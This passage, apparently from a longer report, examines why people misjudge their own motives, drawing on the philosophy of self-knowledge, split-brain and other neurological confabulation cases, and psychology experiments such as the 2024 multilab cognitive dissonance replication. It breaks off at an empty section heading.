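# Why people misjudge their own motives, and what this means for judging whether others are sincere

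## What introspection, confabulation and sincerity are

Self-knowledge is a person's knowledge of what they believe, want and feel, and why. For more than a century neurologists have described patients who explain themselves fluently but wrongly without lying, and since the 1970s psychologists have produced milder versions of this in healthy volunteers. Most people still assume they know themselves well. When a friend asks why they took a job or left a marriage, they usually have an answer, and the friend usually accepts it because nobody else seems better placed to know. A listener deciding whether to trust a professed belief therefore has to allow for speakers who are honest but wrong about themselves.

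This report uses some ordinary words more precisely than usual. A *motive* is the want or interest that actually moves a person to act, judge or believe. A *stated reason* is the explanation the person gives, whether or not it is the real cause. *Sincerity*, in its basic sense, means saying only what you think you believe. Philosophers have proposed stricter definitions, but the basic one is enough for sorting cases.

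### Three questions about a stated belief

Suppose a manager, Ruth, sits on a hiring panel, and one of the applicants, Daniel, is an old friend. She tells the panel that Daniel is the strongest candidate and that his reference letters convinced her. A colleague who wonders how much weight to give this can ask:

1. Does Ruth believe that Daniel is the strongest candidate?
2. Did the letters produce that belief?
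3. Would she hold the belief if it did not serve her?

If Ruth privately thinks another applicant, Priya, is better and just wants her friend in the next office, she is lying. But she may be lying only about her reason. She may honestly rate Daniel highest because she has watched him work for ten years, and cite the letters only because they will sound better to the panel. A colleague who discovers this would be wrong to conclude that she didn't really think Daniel was the best.

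Now suppose that she rates Daniel highest, credits the letters, and believes she is telling the truth, but had made up her mind before she opened them. This is *confabulation*: giving a false or ungrounded explanation without intending to deceive or noticing that it lacks grounds. Bortolotti's *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes a company director in a similar position. The director hires Tim over Arya and cites his confident presentation and relevant experience. Arya matched him on both, and a bias the director is unaware of drove the choice. The director does not answer "I don't know" because, as far as she can tell, she does know.

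Confabulation need not hide a motive. If Ruth favoured Daniel only because his interview came last and was freshest in her mind, she would be just as wrong to give the letters as her reason. The order of the interviews would have caused her judgement without being a motive, so a colleague who looked for a secret interest would find none.

The opposite combination is harder to spot. Ruth reads every letter carefully. When Daniel's referee calls him "independent", she takes it as praise, but when Priya's referee uses the same word, she wonders whether Priya is difficult to manage. The letters do convince her that Daniel is the strongest candidate, so her stated reason is accurate but incomplete. She would have read them differently if she had had nothing to gain from his appointment. Hers is a *self-serving belief*, one that a person holds partly because holding it benefits them.

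Ruth has arrived at it by *self-deception*, a term whose definition philosophers still dispute. At a minimum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), some motivation or emotion leads a person to acquire or keep a false belief despite evidence against it, and the person may behave as if partly aware of the truth. One dispute is whether people do this on purpose. If they do, it is hard to see how they could succeed, since the same person would have to both know the plan and be ignorant of it. The philosopher Alfred Mele's account doesn't require intent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he holds that wanting something to be true makes it easier to believe by influencing how a person gathers and interprets the evidence. Ruth's two readings of "independent" are a small example of this.

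Requiring the belief to be false is awkward for a listener, though. Even if Daniel turns out to be the best candidate, Ruth's way of reaching that view would be just as biased, and a colleague deciding how far to trust her next recommendation would have the same worry. For that purpose, it makes more sense to call it self-deception whenever someone forms or keeps a self-serving belief by handling the evidence in a biased way, whether or not the belief is true.

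| What is going on | Does Ruth believe it? | Did the letters produce the belief? | Would she hold it with nothing to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the belief | No | There is no belief to produce | There is no belief to hold |
| Lie about the reason | Yes | No, and she knows it | Yes |
| Confabulation, neutral cause (interview order) | Yes | No, but she thinks so | Yes |
| Confabulation, hidden motive (friendship) | Yes | No, but she thinks so | No |
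| Self-serving reading of the letters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accurate report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ruth is insincere in the two cases of lying. In the other four she says only what she takes herself to believe, so a colleague who asked only whether she was being honest would treat them alike. Real cases are less clear-cut than the table, because the letters and the friendship can each partly explain her opinion of Daniel. The friendship gives her both a stake in his success and ten years of evidence about him. Asking what she would think if he were a stranger removes both. A fairer test would ask what she would think if she had the same evidence but no stake in his success.

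A confabulated reason can rest on true facts. Bortolotti makes this point in discussing a shopping experiment in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings and then praised the quality of the pair they had picked. She imagines a shopper, Freya, who picks a nightgown because of its position on the table but says she picked it for its softness, and the nightgown really is the softest. Daniel's letters might likewise be the best in the pile. By reading them, the panel can find out whether Ruth has made a good argument for Daniel, but not whether the letters moved her.

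The other is an ambiguity in the question "why". Ruth may hear "Why Daniel?" as a request for reasons to favour him. If so, she is justifying her belief, not claiming anything about how she formed it, so she can't be wrong about that. Some answers that look like confabulation may be justifications of this kind, and Bortolotti accepts that some of the shoppers' answers may have been. She still thinks it more plausible that most of them were trying to explain their choice and got the cause wrong. She also points out that people ordinarily expect the reasons that justify a choice to be among those that motivated it, so a justification that had no influence on the choice is a failure of some kind even when it is not a false report.

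### Knowing what one believes and knowing why

*Introspection* is finding out about one's own mind in a way that other people cannot. According to the minimal conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the process must concern mental states, yield knowledge only of one's own mind, and reach only the present or the very recent past. A woman who learns from a mirror that she is angry has not introspected, since anyone in the room could have learned it the same way. If the panel meets a week after Ruth settled on Daniel, the time limit means she cannot introspect that decision. At best she remembers it, and where her memory fails she can only work out what probably happened, much as her colleagues would.

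She could therefore have excellent access to what she thinks of Daniel but very little access to how she came to think it. Even the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 paper is the best-known attack on self-explanation, denied only that people can observe the causes of their attitudes, and accepted that people know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty". Bortolotti builds on the same distinction. In her view, people who confabulate can still know their own choices and preferences, as the shoppers knew which stockings they had chosen and the director knows that she prefers Tim. The philosopher Peter Carruthers disagrees. He argues that people know their own beliefs and desires by interpretation, as they know other people's, and have special access only to things like inner speech and mental images.

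Most of the experiments test whether people know why they made a choice or judgment, rather than whether they know what their attitudes are, largely because stated reasons are easier to check. Researchers can change one thing, such as the order of the items, for half of the participants, measure how far the choices shift, and compare the shift with what people say influenced them. They can test for self-interest in the same way by giving half the participants a stake in the answer. There is no comparable check for beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, philosophers don't generally accept any measure of attitudes as overriding a person's own report. Psychologists have indirect measures, such as how quickly people pair faces with pleasant words, but they disagree about whether these measure beliefs or mere associations. Choice-blindness experiments,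 in which people accept as their own an option they did not choose, come closest to testing whether people know what their attitudes are.

An experiment of this kind shows what influenced a group, but not whether it influenced every member, so a participant who denies any influence may be right. Nobody can rerun Ruth's week without the friendship, so a colleague who applies the research to her is drawing a conclusion about one person from evidence about people in general.

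The findings surprised people because they conflicted with an older assumption of *privileged access*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, a person with privileged access to her own mental states is better placed than anyone else to know about them. Some philosophers have made much stronger claims. Descartes held in 1641 that he could not doubt that he was thinking, and he appears to have held that a clear and distinct judgement about one's own present thoughts cannot be false. On weaker versions, a person is better placed to know her own mind but can still be wrong about it. In an analogy adapted from the philosopher Crispin Wright, one person looks into a kaleidoscope while others ask what colours she sees. She is the obvious person to ask, but she could be dazzled or colour-blind without knowing it.

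Few philosophers extended the strong claims about self-knowledge to the causes of belief. According to the Stanford entry, it is doubtful that any major philosopher ever thought people infallible about why they judge and decide as they do. Akeel Bilgrami, however, argues that we can be responsible for our actions only if we know the beliefs and desires behind them. Since we are sometimes responsible, he concludes, we must sometimes know them. But a listener cannot use his argument to tell when a speaker knows their own motives.

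Another way to protect the speaker's authority is to deny that reasons are causes. In notes of Ludwig Wittgenstein's lectures, available on the Marxists Internet Archive, causes are a matter for experiment, but "experiments do not produce reasons". Someone who accepts this distinction can say that the letters are still Ruth's reason, because she offers them in support of her view, whatever a psychologist discovers about its origin. The colleague on the panel still needs to know the origin, because Ruth's next friend may come with weak letters, and what she does then depends on what moved her this time.

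The assumption that people can know their own reasons directly is more common in everyday life than in philosophy. People make it whenever they treat "because I read the letters" as settling what someone's reasons were, just as "I have a headache" settles whether that person has one.

### How the word "confabulation" widened

The word "confabulation" comes from Latin words for talking together, and English speakers used it for an ordinary conversation from the mid-fifteenth century, according to the etymology page *confabulation / confab / fable* (2017). The medical sense began with the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff, who in the 1880s described patients with severe memory loss who reported events that had not happened and believed what they said. He called these reports "pseudo-reminiscences". German-speaking neurologists, among them Karl Bonhoeffer, Arnold Pick and Carl Wernicke,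 renamed them *Konfabulationen* in the early 1900s. Hirstein (2009), in *What is confabulation?*, suggests that they were probably thinking of fables. His example of confabulation is a man retired for twenty years who says that he spent yesterday at the office doing the year-end inventory.

On this traditional definition, a confabulation is a false report about a memory, and Hirstein objects to each part of it. A patient who names the wrong day four times in a row and then happens to name the right one is still confabulating. Some patients confabulate without words, by pointing or by adding details to a drawing they are copying from memory. Many of the supposed memories are invented on the spot. The psychologist Morris Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying" drops the restriction to memory, but it also covers every ordinary mistake.

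A false memory can quickly lead to a false explanation. Bortolotti describes a patient called Henry, based on a case of Moscovitch's, who has damage to his frontal lobes. Henry says that he has been married for four months, though he has been married for about thirty years. When asked how he has four children, he replies that they were adopted. Clinicians call his claim about the marriage a primary confabulation and his claim about the adoption a secondary one. Like Ruth's remark about the letters, the secondary confabulation is a plausible account of something that Henry knows to be true, that he has four children, but cannot otherwise explain.

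Hirstein partly credits the wider use to the American neurologist Norman Geschwind, who in 1965 wrote of "confabulatory responses" from patients who described things that were not in front of them or misnamed objects in their hands. Over the following decades researchers applied the word to people who deny being paralysed or blind, to patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and finally to healthy people. Some clinicians resisted, including the psychiatrist Nathaniel Berlyne, who kept the term for falsified memory in patients with amnesia. Coltheart (2017), in *Confabulation and conversation*, rejected that restriction, arguing that confabulation also occurs in other disorders and in healthy people. Psychoanalysts already had a term for some of the same behaviour, "rationalization", which means giving a respectable reason that hides an unrecognised motive. Freud,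 in the Freud Edition's *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929), credits a 1908 paper by Jones with introducing the term.

Writers who use the wide sense mostly no longer require a confabulated claim to be false, and ask instead whether the speaker has grounds for it. On Hirstein's six-part definition, a person confabulates when she makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it, although the thought behind it is ill-grounded, she does not know this, and she *should* know it. The last condition fits a patient well because, as Hirstein explains, she would not have made the claim if her brain were healthy. It is harder to apply to Ruth, whose brain is working normally. If introspection cannot reveal the cause of her preference, there is no obvious sense in which she should have seen it. Bortolotti's account requires only that people are unaware of some key causes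 of their attitude or choice and make an ill-grounded claim about those causes.

Using the word "confabulation" for both the patient and the manager doesn't show that they are doing the same thing. The psychiatrist German Berrios suspects a continuum. *Confabulations (I)* (Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the tendency to make inexact or false statements about oneself and the world, when a conversation calls for something, is probably spread across the whole population. The same review includes a contrary view, at least for memory, from the neurologist Armin Schnider, who holds that healthy people's false memories arise mostly from normal processes when the brain first stores an event, and patients' mostly from a fault in recall. Hirstein's theory also requires damage both to memory or perception and to the processes that check their output, and Ruth has neither.

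Researchers also disagree about what confabulators are trying to do. Stammers, in *Confabulation, explanation, and the pursuit of resonant meaning*, describes two camps. One traces the explanations of both people with dementia and healthy people to a single drive to find causes. The other holds that the patients' stories serve a social purpose and are not attempts to find causes. If the first camp is right, a patient like Henry shows an exaggerated form of what Ruth does. If the second is right, evidence about Ruth will have to come from people like her.

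## Case reports: split-brain patients and other neurological confabulation

Split-brain patients have had the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, surgically cut. The operation is a last resort against severe epilepsy, meant to keep seizures from spreading between the halves. Patients say they feel no different afterwards, and many hold jobs. In a laboratory, though, a researcher can get them to do something for a reason that the researcher knows but they cannot put into words, and then ask them why they did it. Their answers are among the best-known examples of confabulation.

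### How the researchers hide the cause

Each hemisphere of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand and receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. People with an intact corpus callosum can still name things they see on either side, because it carries information between the hemispheres. After it is completely cut, a picture that reaches only the right hemisphere doesn't get to the part of the brain that could name it.

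According to LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, Michael Gazzaniga worked out how to test human patients in the early 1960s, as a graduate student in Roger Sperry's laboratory at Caltech. The patient stares at a dot in the middle of a screen. The researcher flashes a picture or a word to one side of the dot for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patient to turn his eyes to it. If it appears on the right, he can name it. If it appears on the left, he typically says he saw nothing, yet his left hand can pick out a matching object.

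Touch works the same way. In *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller describes putting a comb in a patient's left hand while the patient's eyes are closed. The patient can't say what he is holding, but if Miller tells him to use it, he runs it through his hair.

### What the patients said

In the 1970s Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux began testing a new group of patients, who had undergone the operation at Dartmouth. In their most famous trial they showed one man two pictures at once, a chicken claw to the right of the dot and a snow scene to the left, and had him point with each hand to a related picture. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said it was simple. The claw went with the chicken, and "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". Marinsek, Turner and colleagues (2014)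 give this wording in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, and LeDoux recalled almost the same words decades later to Huggett (2024), in *Joseph LeDoux, the split brain and a traveling magic show*. The man's left hand had chosen the shovel because of the snow, but he could not talk about the snow, so he explained the shovel by the picture he could talk about.

The researchers also flashed written commands. When one patient's right hemisphere received the instruction to stand up, he stood. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, report that he said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. LeDoux and colleagues give his answer as "Oh, I needed to stretch". Either explanation would have seemed plausible to someone who had not seen the command. It is unclear whether the two accounts describe separate trials or are different recollections of the same one.

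In another trial, a patient saw the word "smile" on the left and "face" on the right, and drew a smiling face. When asked why, he said, "What do you want, a sad face? Who wants a sad face around?"

Some of these answers are better evidence of confabulation than others. The remarks about the sad face and the chicken shed may have been justifications, as may some of the shoppers' praise for their stockings. But someone who says he stood up because he was thirsty is reporting a desire of his own, and that desire did not make him stand.

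Sometimes a patient drew a conclusion about his own character. Sperry and two colleagues showed pictures to the right hemisphere of a patient called L.B., who judged each with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After three thumbs-down in a row, the experimenter asked about the last one, and L.B. said, "Guess I'm antisocial." He had inferred a trait in himself by watching his own hand, which is a plain case of self-attribution.

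A more recent example comes from *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025), a study of a new group of patients in Germany. One of them, T.J., had to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task at which split-brain patients often do badly with the right hand. With her right hand she couldn't even arrange the blocks in a square, and after some effort she said there was something wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly copied five of six patterns.

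Patients don't always claim the unwanted action as their own. A woman whose case Van Wagenen and Herren published in 1940 found herself opening a door with her right hand while her left tried to push it shut. She knew she wasn't in control of the left hand and attributed this to badly coordinated muscles. Marinsek and Gazzaniga point out that patients like her never conclude that a second mind is at work.

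### Gazzaniga's interpreter

LeDoux told Huggett that the researchers drove a camper trailer to the patients' homes, tested them during the day, and talked over the results in a bar at night. They came to think that everyone does what the man with the shovel did. People act, often without controlling what they do, and then fit the action into a story about themselves. LeDoux gives Gazzaniga most of the credit for the idea.

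Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces explanations for whatever a person does or feels. The argument is roughly that the patient's speech comes from his left hemisphere, which has no access to the cause of his action in the right. He could say "I don't know", but he gives a plausible reason instead, so something in the left hemisphere must build reasons out of whatever information it has. Surgery that only cuts fibres is unlikely to have created such a system, so healthy people probably have it too, and it may be part of why they feel unified and in control of what they do.

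LeDoux and colleagues use Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain why the interpreter comes up with reasons. According to the theory, people feel stress when what happens doesn't match what they expect, and they try to get rid of it. A man who sees his body do something he didn't start experiences such a mismatch, and coming up with a reason relieves the stress.

Experiments provide better evidence than the conversations for part of this theory. Marinsek and colleagues review one in which Gazzaniga and Charlotte Smylie showed pairs of pictures, such as a match and a log, to one hemisphere at a time and asked the patient to point to what the two would produce together. Only the left hemisphere could work out that a match and a log would produce a bonfire, although both hemispheres had a good vocabulary. In a memory experiment, patients using the left hemisphere wrongly recognised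 scenes that merely fitted the theme of the ones they had seen, while the right hemisphere's memory was accurate. These results support the idea that the left hemisphere is good at inferring causes and quick to fill gaps. They don't show that it supplies people's reasons for their own actions, and the evidence for that claim is still mainly the shovel and drink cases.

### Why the inference to healthy people is weak

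Researchers have retold these stories many times without reporting how many commands a patient obeyed or how often he answered "I don't know". LeDoux and colleagues say only that the patient "routinely" had an explanation. Details also differ between accounts. In *A Divided Mind* (1977), the original report on a patient called P.S., LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga wrote that his left hemisphere spelled the word "silly" when they asked about his mood. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) attribute the answer to his right hemisphere. This discrepancy is unimportant in itself, but it is a reason to be careful with exchanges that survive mainly as quotations.

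P.S. had severe convulsions at about the age of two, which began in the left side of his brain, and his right hemisphere had more language than researchers had seen in any other split-brain patient. It could read questions and spell out answers with Scrabble letters. Without that ability he could not have obeyed a written command to stand. The 1977 report warned that his case showed what can exist "rather than what necessarily exists normally". Myers (1984), in a Caltech thesis, acknowledged worries about the small number of split-brain patients and the effects of long-term epilepsy, but thought the patients were probably representative of normal brains. A recent Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract still describes brain scans of only eight patients, six of whom had complete cuts.

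The most serious problem with comparing the patient to healthy people is that his speaking hemisphere was cut off from the cause of his action, and theirs is not. Goel (2014), in *Reason and less*, illustrates the difference with a hiring decision much like Ruth's. An employer chooses the more attractive of two similar applicants and cites the applicant's degree. The degree doesn't fully explain the choice, but it usually played some part in it, whereas the chicken shed played no part in the patient's choice of the shovel. Goel therefore thinks that the dissimilarities between the two cases may outweigh the similarities. A listener can still learn something about a speaker from an incomplete reason, but could learn nothing from the patient's reason about why his left hand moved.

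Recent work makes the difference look larger. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned patients whose surgeons had left part of the corpus callosum uncut. Activity in the two hemispheres was still widely coordinated, and the patients showed no behavioural signs of disconnection, including one man who had only a centimetre of fibres left. When Bekir and colleagues tested this man, he named four out of five objects that he held in his left hand. They saw him about six years after surgery, so his brain may have reorganised itself. Still, if so few fibres can carry what the speaking hemisphere needs, the split-brain patient's ignorance is a poor model for anyone whose corpus callosum is whole. When Ruth fails to notice what moved her, the cause must be something other than a missing connection between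 her hemispheres.

The interpreter theory itself gives another reason for caution in generalizing from split-brain patients to healthy people. Marinsek and colleagues propose that the left hemisphere forms explanations while the right tests them and rejects those that don't fit. On that view, a split-brain patient has lost both the information about the cause and a check on bad guesses, so he should confabulate more freely than a healthy person. Evidence that healthy people confabulate therefore has to come from experiments on them, though none of this shows that they know their own reasons.

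### One mind or two?

The interpreter story assumes that the man who talked about the chicken shed had no access to the snow scene. Some researchers now doubt that the separation is so complete. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review whose contributors disagree on this question, reports that all patients tested could say whether and where something had appeared, anywhere in their field of view. When earlier patients said that they saw "nothing", they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name it. In experiments by Yair Pinto and colleagues, it made no difference whether patients answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. Pinto and Edward de Haan take such results to mean that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

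Gazzaniga and his colleagues think that there are two streams of consciousness, and that the hemispheres have learned to signal each other, for example through tiny movements of the eyes or face. Bekir and colleagues found the classic deficits in all three of their patients with complete cuts. One failed all three attempts to count the fingers held up on her left side, and none could reliably match a touch on one hand to the same spot on the other. But the tests were short. One patient named three of five objects in his left hand, which the researchers scored as no better than chance. The dispute was unresolved in March 2026, when the two camps presented opposite findings at a symposium, *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's programme. De Haan reported patients who recognised objects throughout the visual field and could respond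 either way, even when they were confident of having seen them. Miller reported no sign of unified control in a version of Pinto's task that tracked the patients' eyes.

The famous cases are harder to use whether split-brain patients have one mind or two. If there is one mind, the patient may have known something about the snow scene but been unable to put it into words, so he fell back on the chicken. If there are two, the one that talks is explaining what the other did, so its mistake isn't about itself. The interpretation of T.J.'s case depends on the same question. When Bekir and colleagues put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing there, although in another test she located every touch on that hand by pointing with its thumb. If she had one mind, she was wrong about her own sensation, but if she had two, the one speaking may have been right that it felt nothing.

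### Denial of paralysis and confabulation in amnesia

Other neurological patients make similar mistakes without having had surgery. Some people paralysed on one side by brain damage deny their paralysis, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. Anthony Marcel and colleagues asked such patients how well they could do tasks that needed the paralysed limb. According to Marinsek and colleagues, patients with right-hemisphere damage consistently overestimated their ability, and only they still did so immediately after trying the task and failing.

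Marinsek and colleagues connect this with their view that the right hemisphere rejects bad explanations. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* gives the interpreter a different role and suggests that the damage can disconnect it from the rest of the person's awareness. The two proposals differ over whether the patient lacks the information or fails to use it. The same question arises about healthy people who miss a motive obvious to everyone else.

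Amnesia can leave a similar gap between what people do and what they can report. The patient known as H.M., who lost the ability to form new conscious memories after brain surgery, learned to draw while looking at his hand in a mirror. Patients like him could learn a skill without remembering learning it. But memory loss alone need not lead a patient to invent a past. On Hirstein's theory, a patient like Henry has a second fault. He has a gap in his memory to explain, and the process that should reject a bad explanation fails.

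### Wrong without lying

None of these patients seems to be lying. Henry was not hiding the length of his marriage, and the man who stood up was not hiding the command, because as far as anyone can tell he could not have reported it. Denial of paralysis is the more convincing case, because patients stick to their estimates immediately after failing, when someone trying to save face would have good reason to back down. In a related disorder, a woman believed that her left arm belonged to her mother. After researchers ran cold water into her left ear, she said for up to two hours that the arm was her own, which would be hard to explain if she had been lying.

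A split-brain patient who has no idea why he stood up might offer a reason just to be helpful, half knowing that it is a guess. That would be a harmless bluff, but not sincere in the basic sense. L.B.'s "Guess I'm antisocial" could also be a joke. Marinsek and colleagues describe the answer about the shovel as quick and confident, which counts against a bluff there, though a good bluffer is quick and confident too. De Haan's recent confidence ratings concern what patients saw. Asking patients how sure they are of why they acted, and what else might explain it, would be a simple way to find out whether they believe the reasons they give.

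## Experiments that hide a cause and ask for the reason

Psychologists can influence healthy people in ways they are unlikely to notice. They vary one factor between randomly assigned groups, measure the difference it makes, and ask the volunteers what influenced them. The volunteers may deny that a factor affected them when it did, or credit one that had no effect.

These experiments rely on a difference between groups to show that the hidden cause had an effect. If that difference was a fluke, the volunteers who denied any influence were right. Many of the best-known experiments are about fifty years old or more and used a few dozen people, so it matters whether later researchers got the same results.

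### False heartbeats and fake pills

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1967 experiment in which Valins and Ray recruited people who were afraid of snakes and attached them to what looked like equipment for recording their heart rate. The volunteers watched slides of snakes mixed with slides of the word "shock", and received an electric shock after each "shock" slide. Meanwhile they listened to a rhythm that they took to be their own heartbeat. After a few rounds it sped up for the shock slides, but it never changed for the snakes. Valins and Ray then asked the volunteers to approach a 30-inch boa constrictor and touch it if they could. These volunteers went closer than others who had heard the same sounds but believed they were meaningless noise.

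The proposed explanation is self-attribution. A woman who hears her heart stay calm at the sight of a snake concludes that she is less afraid of snakes than she thought, so she dares to go nearer. Yet when the researchers asked participants how frightened of snakes they were, both groups gave much the same answers. Nisbett and Wilson found that in most of the comparable experiments they could trace, the groups behaved differently but described their feelings alike. They also wrote to the investigators to ask whether the people whose behaviour changed most had reported the greatest change in feeling. Only three still had the data to answer, and in each case the correlation was close to zero.

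Other researchers have had trouble repeating the snake result. Borkovec and Glasgow, in *Boundary conditions of false heart-rate feedback effects on avoidance behavior*, divided 48 women who feared snakes into four groups and found the effect only among those who had not taken a behavioural test before the slides. The women who had taken the test also had stronger real heart reactions to the slides, so they may have had better evidence of their fear than the recording. *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior* reports a partial replication in which the groups did not differ on any measure of fear. If the false heartbeats changed nothing, the volunteers were right to report no change.

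Nisbett had run a similar experiment with Stanley Schachter in 1966. Volunteers took increasingly strong electric shocks, some after swallowing a pill they thought would cause palpitations, trembling and butterflies in the stomach. The pill did nothing, but those who took it could blame it for their symptoms of fear, and they accepted four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. When an interviewer asked one group of twelve why they had taken so much, a typical answer was "Gee, I don't really know", followed by a remark about building radios as a boy and perhaps getting used to shocks. Only three of the twelve said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the theory, they typically said that many people probably did think that way, but they hadn't.

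Storms and Nisbett used the same method with people who had insomnia. Those told that a pill would keep them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, presumably because they blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it. Those told it would relax them took 42% longer. When asked why they had slept better or worse, they mentioned an exam that was over, trouble with a girlfriend, or the time of the week. Almost all insisted they had forgotten the pill as soon as they had taken it.

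The insomniacs' answers are better examples of confabulation than the other set, because the insomniacs seem to have believed them. A man who says "I don't really know" before mentioning his radios is openly guessing. An exam can keep someone awake, though, so the insomniacs' reasons may have been true of particular nights without explaining why one group slept better than the other.

### Opinions that changed unnoticed

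Bem and McConnell used a standard procedure in which students write an essay against their own opinion. Students usually move towards the position they defended if they felt free to refuse, but not if the experimenter forced them or paid them well. Bem and McConnell recorded the students' opinions a week beforehand. After the essay, they asked the students what they thought now and what they had thought a week earlier. Students in the control group remembered accurately, but those whose opinions had shifted reported that they had thought the same thing all along. This fitted Bem's theory that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour.

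In 1973 Goethals and Reckman surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools racially. A week or two later they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three, with a fourth student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check. The students who had favoured busing remembered opposing it, even more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their minds.

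Written arguments can have a similar effect. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recruited 128 students who either believed or disbelieved that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks after stating their belief, the students read a one-sided text for or against it. Their memories of their original beliefs were biased towards their current ones, and students whose beliefs had changed more remembered less accurately. Wolfe and Williams discuss a theory that people assume their opinions are stable and infer their old opinions from their current ones.

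This is a failure of memory, not of introspection in the strict sense, which doesn't cover what someone thought a week ago. But someone who doesn't know that her opinion has changed has no reason to ask what changed it. If Ruth had once thought Daniel's work mediocre and come to like it only after they became friends, she might honestly tell the panel that she had always rated him highly.

Forgetting may even be part of how such changes happen. *Awareness and attitude change in the forced-compliance paradigm* describes an experiment on 45 students, some of whom were reminded of their original opinion. Those reminded after they had concluded what they now thought showed a change of attitude, but those reminded earlier did not. This result is hard to reconcile with cognitive dissonance theory. Greenwald (1975) explains that this theory predicts more change when people clearly remember their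 original opinion, because its conflict with what they have done is plainer, while Bem's theory predicts less. Earlier experiments with reminders had found effects in both directions.

### The dissonance experiments and the 2024 replication

According to Festinger's theory, students who write against their own opinion feel discomfort and relieve it by changing the opinion. Experimenters who tested the theory published almost nothing about how their volunteers explained themselves. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experimenters had asked and been disappointed by the answers, so they wrote to two leading figures, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo. Aronson replied that people tended to call the theory very plausible and say that others had probably reasoned that way, but that they themselves had not. Zimbardo couldn't remember anyone describing dissonance reduction. When he pointed out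 to volunteers that they had learned faster during a second round of painful shocks, a typical reply was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down."

Nisbett and Wilson counted these denials as evidence that people lack access to their own reasoning. That is fair only if the reasoning took place, and the best test so far casts doubt on part of it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) was based on a 1983 experiment in which students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus. The original experiment had ten people in each group and found a difference of 2.4 standard deviations, while a typical effect in social psychology is less than half a standard deviation.

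For the replication, 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 people. In most laboratories, one group was told to write arguments for raising tuition fees. A second group got the same task with a reminder that they were free to refuse, and a third, also free to refuse, wrote about other topics. According to the theory, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more, since they can't tell themselves that they were only following instructions. Students who got the reminder did feel freer to decline (6.5 on a nine-point scale, against 4.4). But their opinions of the fee increase differed from those of the students who got no reminder by only 0.03 of a standard deviation, in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

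Students who had argued for higher fees did become slightly more favourable to them than students who had written about something else, by 0.26 of a standard deviation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, who helped lead the project, says that this tends to support the core of the theory. The essay writers also reported more discomfort and conflict, as the theory predicts. But among those who had been free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the increase afterwards, which one would not expect if they had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. The essay writers may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments.

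Defenders of the original finding replied that the students without a reminder had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answer that nine earlier studies had comparison groups who felt even freer, and that researchers had still read the results as support for the theory. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* reanalyzes the same data by how free each student felt, whatever the instructions, and finds that felt freedom was related to the change in attitude. Sleegers and colleagues are cautious about this result because the students were not randomly assigned to feel more or less free. A student with a strong opinion about fees might feel less free while arguing against it and also be less likely to give it up.

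Nisbett and Wilson had anticipated part of the problem. They argued that even if the dissonance theory was wrong, something the experimenters did had produced the difference between the groups, and the volunteers never mentioned it. This defence works only if there was a real difference. On the evidence from 2024, a student in one of the classic experiments would have been right to deny that the freedom to refuse had affected her opinion, though she might still have been wrong to deny that writing the essay had. Vaidis and colleagues compared opinions before and after the essay but did not ask students to recall their original opinions, so Bem and McConnell's finding about memory remains untested on this scale. That finding rested on 48 people in three groups. Most of the earlier experiments that Sleegers and colleagues list also had fewer than 25 people per group.

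### Influences that people missed

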